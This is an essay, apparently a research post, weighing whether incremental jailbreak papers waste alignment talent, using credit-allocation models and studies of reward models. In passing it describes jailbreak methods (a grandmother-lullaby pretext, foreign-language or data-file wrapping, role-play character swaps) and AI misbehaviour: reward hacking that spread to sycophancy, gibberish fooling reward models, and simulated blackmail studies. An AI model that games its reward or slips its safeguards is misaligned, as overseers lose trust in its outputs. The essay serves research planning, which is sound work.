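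The evidence of a contribution is weakest for a paper that modifies a known attack and reports a small gain on undefended models. A few such papers will turn out to matter, as GCG did, but GCG's gain was far too large to mistake for noise.

An author with a smaller gain can test whether the attack exploits something new. If X′ is a variation on an older attack X, she can train an open model to resist X and then try X′ on it. If the model also resists X′, defenders who have dealt with X already have most of what they need to stop X′. If X′ still works while other rewordings of X fail, X′ probably exploits something that X does not, and the paper should be about that difference rather than the five-point gain.

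## Whether the talent is well allocated for alignment

An incremental attack paper takes no talent away from alignment if its author would never have worked on alignment anyway, even if the paper is nearly worthless. The claim that these papers waste talent has four premises: early-career effort is scarce, another incremental attack adds little, better uses for the effort exist, and the authors would take them up. The first three hold up fairly well. The fourth is the weakest, because many of the authors may be students of computer security or natural language processing who need a publishable project in their own field.

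### Scarce supervisors and neglected topics

Fellowships turn away most applicants, so alignment research has enough willing newcomers, but it is short of experienced supervisors. An attack project therefore takes away from alignment research when its mentor could have supervised work on misalignment instead. A security professor who helps a doctoral student with a jailbreak paper usually could not have supervised that work.

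Safety researchers have many other topics to work on. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about making better use of human feedback, and ten were about robustness. Only one was about model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately build to show deception or similar behavior. None was about the risks of AI systems interacting with one another, or about controlling models that may be misaligned. Delaney, Guest and Williams expected companies to have little reason to do more on model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design, which includes systems with formal proofs of how they will behave. Researchers outside the companies who choose these topics are less likely to duplicate work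 a company would have done anyway.

The list is more than two years old, and Anthropic has since published sabotage evaluations and its fellows' study of blackmail in simulated companies. A shortage of papers also doesn't show that a topic is promising, and Delaney and colleagues deliberately didn't assess whether the topics were.

It also doesn't show that attack papers caused the shortage. In Silva and Oduro's count, agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason, fell from 17.6% of 34 safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% of 1,282 in 2025. That is a change from about six papers to about eight, so the share fell because the rest of the field grew. Attack research may have absorbed people who would have become theorists, or it may have brought in people who had never heard of agent foundations. Either would be consistent with these shares and with the ratio of 422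 red-teaming papers to 28 on control and related topics.

### Who would have worked on alignment

Suppose 100 people each write an incremental attack paper, and 60 of them are security students, 30 study language processing, and 10 went into research to work on AI safety. If all 100 stopped working on jailbreaks, alignment would gain about ten projects, because the other 90 would write different papers on security and language.

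These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Outsiders are probably the majority, since the conference tracker could link only a small share of recent safety papers to a safety organization or funder. In the two fellowships with public project lists, where most people presumably do want to work on AI safety, only about 3% to 6% of projects were on attacks.

*The Jailbreak Arms Race (And Why Defense Keeps Losing)*, an opinion piece, cites conversations with several researchers who moved away from defense because reviewers expect much more of defense papers than of attack papers. This anecdotal evidence suggests that attack research may draw people mainly from defense, which would be a loss for security and only indirectly for work on misalignment.

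Changing topic is also harder for a student than critics assume. A doctoral student in security who becomes convinced that agent foundations is more important still usually needs a supervisor who can judge work in that field, and often a grant that covers it.

The charge that talent is misallocated fits best when someone already wants to work on misalignment, has a mentor who could supervise that work, and instead picks a small jailbreak project because it is sure to produce a paper. All four of the charge's premises are true in that case. The fellowship lists suggest such cases are fairly uncommon, at least where mentors propose the projects.

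### Misuse and misalignment

How bad the allocation looks also depends on which danger worries you. Jailbreak resistance mainly protects against misuse by people who want a model's help in doing harm. It does little about a model that pursues its own aims, since such a model can misbehave without being tricked.

People who think misuse could be catastrophic have good reason to want more robust models. *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2023) makes this case, citing cyberattacks, political persuasion and biological weapons. But in the discussion of the paper, its author wanted robustness to make up no more than 5% or 10% of the research by people focused on AI safety. Red-teaming and adversarial robustness make up about 25% of safety papers at the big conferences, while attacks make up no more than 10% of projects at SPAR and MATS. By this standard, newcomers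 committed to AI safety are not overinvesting in attacks. The conference figure is high largely because it includes work by people who don't focus on AI safety, and the limit was not meant to apply to them.

Refusals aren't the only protection against misuse. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* discusses how a company could prevent disasters even if people can jailbreak its models. Large-scale cybercrime would probably take many queries, which gives the company a chance to notice. Biological misuse is harder to catch this way because a few conversations might be enough, but the company could leave the most hazardous material out of the training data. If such measures work, society can tolerate imperfectly robust models, and each further jailbreak matters less.

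### When the attacker is the training process

Robustness may still matter for misalignment, because developers use AI systems to train and check other AI systems. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, calls the systems that do this training and checking "helpers". One common helper is a reward model, which learns from human ratings to score another model's answers. Training then pushes that model toward high-scoring answers. If the reward model has a weakness, the model being trained tends to learn to exploit it, even without an attacker.

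Selecting for high scores can make a small flaw in the scorer matter a great deal. Suppose a reward model overrates one answer in a thousand so badly that it ranks that answer above every good one. An answer picked at random has a 0.1% chance of being overrated. If a developer generates 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Researchers meet the same problem when they give a jailbreak many attempts and a faulty judge eventually counts a failed one as a success.

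Reward models do have such flaws. The essay cites some that gave high scores to gibberish, and *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes earlier work in which structured gibberish disrupted an automatic evaluation so thoroughly that even trivial models scored well. Developers limit the damage by training the main model to maximize

r − β × KL,

where r is the reward model's score, KL measures how far the main model has drifted from its starting point, and β sets the penalty for drifting. This keeps the model away from the strangest exploits, but also limits how much it can improve.

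More capable systems may still have these weaknesses. FAR.AI's best evidence for this comes from the board game Go. Its researchers trained a program to attack KataGo, which plays better than any human. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power that went into KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. A later attacker still won 76% when KataGo searched ten million positions. Go is a narrow game, so general systems may turn out differently, but Go programs are designed almost entirely to withstand an opponent.

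The essay rates the risk of exploitation as high when a helper model's scores directly train the main model, and as low to medium when people use the helper only to check the finished model. These ratings are subjective, but they suggest which attacks matter for alignment. Unlike another role-play prompt for a chatbot, an attack on a reward model or an automated overseer tests something that alignment methods depend on.

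Alignment researchers learn much more from an attack paper that shows bad behavior spreading from one task to another than from one that reports a higher success rate. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) is an example. It trains one model, the Hacker, to find weaknesses in a fixed reward model, and another, the Auditor, to recognize exploits from the reward model's internal activity. A Hacker trained to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic, though it wasn't directly rewarded for flattery. An Auditor trained on one kind of exploit helped suppress others.

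A good reply to FAR.AI's worry about reward models is that developers can keep collecting human ratings during training. When the main model starts to exploit a flaw in the reward model, people see the bad answers and mark them down. The reward model only has to be accurate about the answers the main model currently gives, and poor robustness means that training needs more human ratings. This works if each correction also fixes similar flaws. If people have to correct nearly every exploit separately, the ratings could become too expensive. The approach also fails if the answers are too difficult for people to judge, which is when developers would most want to rely on an automated overseer.

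FAR.AI makes one of the best arguments for studying robustness, but that argument is a weak reason to write another jailbreak paper. Its essay describes the area as fairly crowded, with only modest progress, and advises people to be selective rather than rush in. FAR.AI prefers alignment methods that still work when some of the systems checking the main model fail. For example, developers could keep the main model from querying those systems, or use several different kinds of check. They could also return the main model to an earlier version once the checking systems have improved, and retrain it from there so that the same trick doesn't work again.

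### Jailbreaks as evidence of misalignment

Another argument is that jailbreaks already reveal misalignment. The forum post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* disputes the optimistic view that capable models will pick up human values because those values are all over their training data. If that view were right, the post argues, "don't help people cause obvious serious harm" should be among the easiest rules to learn, because it is simple, common in the data, and heavily reinforced in training, and companies have strong commercial reasons to get it right. Yet a model that refuses a request in English may comply when the same request arrives in another language or inside a data file. The post concludes that models learned narrow habits that only look like the rule.

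Commenters raised two objections. One is that a language model can play many characters, and only a character has values. On this view, a role-play jailbreak replaces the well-behaved assistant with another character and shows nothing wrong with the assistant. The post's author replies that the safety of the whole system is what matters, and a system isn't safe if a stranger can so easily swap the character.

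The other objection is that being fooled is different from having bad values. In one old jailbreak, the user claims that their late grandmother used to recite a recipe for napalm as a lullaby. A model that believes this and wants to comfort the user is gullible, but its motives may be fine. The author deliberately chose cases in which the model seems to know that the request is harmful, so the objection doesn't apply to them. It is unclear how many successful jailbreaks depend on a false story, but researchers could find out by sorting collections of jailbreaks that people have used.

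The post is persuasive about how shallow trained refusal can be but less so about motives, since a jailbroken model typically does what its user asks rather than pursuing a goal of its own. Even if the post is right, one more jailbreak adds almost nothing to the argument. Optimists and pessimists would both have expected the next variant to work on some undefended model, so its success doesn't favor either view. A model that nobody could jailbreak would be more informative, although by the post's reasoning it would be only weak evidence that alignment is easy, because it would have taken years of trial and error.

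### What companies would pay for anyway

Companies don't want their models to embarrass them, so they have a reason to fund work on jailbreak resistance even if early-career researchers don't contribute. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a simple model in which a company spends money on safety until another dollar there would bring in no more than another dollar spent on making its AI more capable. If outsiders do some of the commercially useful safety work for free, the company can spend less on it, and the total amount of that work barely changes. According to the post, this applies much less to work that helps prevent a catastrophe but does little for the company's business.

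Delaney and colleagues argue that robustness is probably less neglected than the number of papers suggests, because companies need it to sell AI for high-stakes uses and may keep their results secret to avoid helping attackers. Davies's finding that resistance to jailbreaks depends on where companies invest is consistent with this view.

FAR.AI found the safeguards on two of four leading models easy to break, so clearly not all companies invest enough in them. A company also bears only part of the harm when someone misuses its model, so the level of safety that suits its business can be too low for everyone else. Outside researchers can still change how much a company wants to spend on safeguards.

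The same post gives a reason to think attack papers might do that. It argues that visible failures make companies and governments take risks more seriously, and that safety work which prevents small failures can reduce this pressure. The post doesn't discuss jailbreak papers, but we can infer that they add to the pressure, since publishing a jailbreak makes a failure visible. Publication only helps if people notice, though, and a five-point gain on a public benchmark won't get the US government's attention the way the single jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 did.

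### How credit draws people to the same problem

Researchers can crowd into one problem even when all of them would prefer a better allocation. In *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit*, Kleinberg and Oren model how this happens. In their model, each researcher picks the one project that offers them the most expected credit, and has some chance of succeeding at it. The community gains a project's value if at least one person succeeds.

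Take an invented community of ten. Problem A is worth 1, and each person who tries it has a 90% chance of success. Problem B is worth 3, with a 20% chance for each person. If a people work on A and b on B, the expected value to the community is

(1 − 0.1ᵃ) + 3 × (1 − 0.8ᵇ).

The best split is one person on A and nine on B, for an expected value of 3.50. A second person on A would add only 0.09, because the first will probably succeed anyway, while the ninth person on B adds 0.10.

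If everyone who solves a problem shares its credit equally, three people choose A and expect 0.33 each, and seven choose B and expect 0.34 each. Nobody gains by switching, since someone who moved from A to B would expect 0.31, and someone who moved from B to A would expect 0.25. The total expected value is 3.37, close to the best possible.

If every success instead earns full credit, however many others succeed, each person expects 0.9 from A and 0.6 from B. All ten therefore choose A, and the community gets a value of about 1.

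| How researchers choose | On A | On B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible split | 1 | 9 | 3.50 |
| Successful researchers share the credit | 3 | 7 | 3.37 |
| Every success earns full credit | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |

Jailbreak researchers who solve the same problem may each get closer to full credit than to shared credit, because a slightly different attack can count as a new paper. Even among structural biologists, Hill and Stein found that papers that lost a race received only 21% fewer citations. If everyone who solved A lost 21% of the credit, the expected credit from working on A would be 0.9 × 0.79 = 0.71, which is more than B offers, so all ten would still choose A.

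*Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects* (Carmon, Fosli and Gruver, 2018) examined several such changes to the model. When researchers share credit, their choices always achieve at least half of the best possible value, a guarantee that doesn't hold when each gets full credit. Fear of being scooped improved the outcome by driving people away from crowded projects, while refusing to take risks could make it far worse. In the invented case, ten people who each insisted on at least a 50% chance of success would all choose A, however credit was divided. A student who needs a paper to get the next placement may well be that cautious.

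According to Kleinberg and Oren, a community can become more productive by giving a hard problem more credit than it seems to deserve. If solving B earned between about 5.2 and 10 units of credit instead of 3, and the successful researchers shared it, one person would choose A and nine would choose B. If every success earned the full amount, extra credit alone wouldn't produce this mix, because nobody would choose B below 4.5 units and everyone would above that, for an expected value of 2.68. A conference that wants a better mix would also have to give less credit for the tenth variant of A.

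The model assigns no value to a second solution, although replication is useful, and it leaves out what people learn from failed attempts. It also assumes that everyone knows what each problem is worth and how likely they are to solve it, but people in alignment disagree about both.

The model's most important simplification is that all ten researchers are able and willing to work on either problem. If seven are security students who will work on A whatever the rewards, better incentives can move only three people to B, which raises the expected value from 1 to 2.46 instead of 3.50. The model shows how credit could misdirect researchers, but the size of the loss depends on how many of them could and would work on B.

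### Attack papers as training

Some people defend incremental attack papers as training. A student learns to run experiments, question a defense and write up a result, and may later use those skills on harder problems. This is plausible for some kinds of alignment research. For example, people who test control measures have to work out how a misaligned model might get around them, and building adaptive attacks is practice for that. The skills are less useful for agent foundations or other mathematical theory.

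A student whose first paper is about jailbreaks may also get offers to work on more jailbreaks, and stay in the area because they are known for it. They could have learned the same skills by attacking a reward model.

Career data could show which happens more often, but nobody seems to have collected it. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* similarly complains that nobody can evaluate career advice in general without data on success rates and candidate quality.

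A reasonable study would start with people whose first paper, in 2023 or 2024, was an incremental attack. It would match them by university, seniority and earlier interest in safety with students whose first paper was on a defense, interpretability or ordinary language processing. Three years later, it would check how many in each group worked on misalignment, counting blog posts and company reports as well as conference papers. Individual successes aren't enough to support the training argument. Even if 15% of the attack authors moved into misalignment research, the share among the matched students would have to be lower.

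Such a study would need nearly 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 15%. Silva and Oduro's 422 red-teaming papers have at most 422 first authors, so researchers would have to include preprints or co-authors, or settle for detecting only larger effects.

ICLR publishes reviewers' scores for both accepted and rejected papers, so one could compare the later work of researchers whose attack papers were narrowly accepted with that of researchers whose attack papers were narrowly rejected. If the accepted group went on to write more attack papers and do less work on misalignment than the rejected group, that would suggest that early success keeps people in the area where they started. However, this would measure the effect of having an attack paper accepted, not the effect of learning to write one.

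### When agents write the variants

Now that AI agents can produce incremental attacks, as *Claudini* showed, human effort spent on them is worth less. In the invented community, suppose an agent solves A on its own. It is then best for all ten people to work on B, and the expected value rises from 3.50 to 3.68. But if people still earn full credit for their own versions of A, they will all keep working on A, and the value will still be 1.

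Automation may not reduce the number of papers, because it makes them faster to write as well as less valuable. A student with an agent could write three attack papers in the time one used to take. The number would fall only if reviewers stopped giving much credit for results that an agent can produce overnight.

The argument that these papers train newcomers also gets weaker, because a newcomer who watches an agent adjust an attack learns less than one who had to find out why the attack failed.

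People still have to decide what to attack and whether a successful attack is meaningful. Agents do best when every attempt returns a score, and much research on misalignment has no score that anyone trusts. In that research, a person has to work out what scheming would look like in a particular system, or notice that a reward model is favoring answers that only look good. A newcomer to alignment might sensibly use an agent to run the known attacks on an automated overseer in the first week, then spend the remaining weeks finding out why some of them worked.
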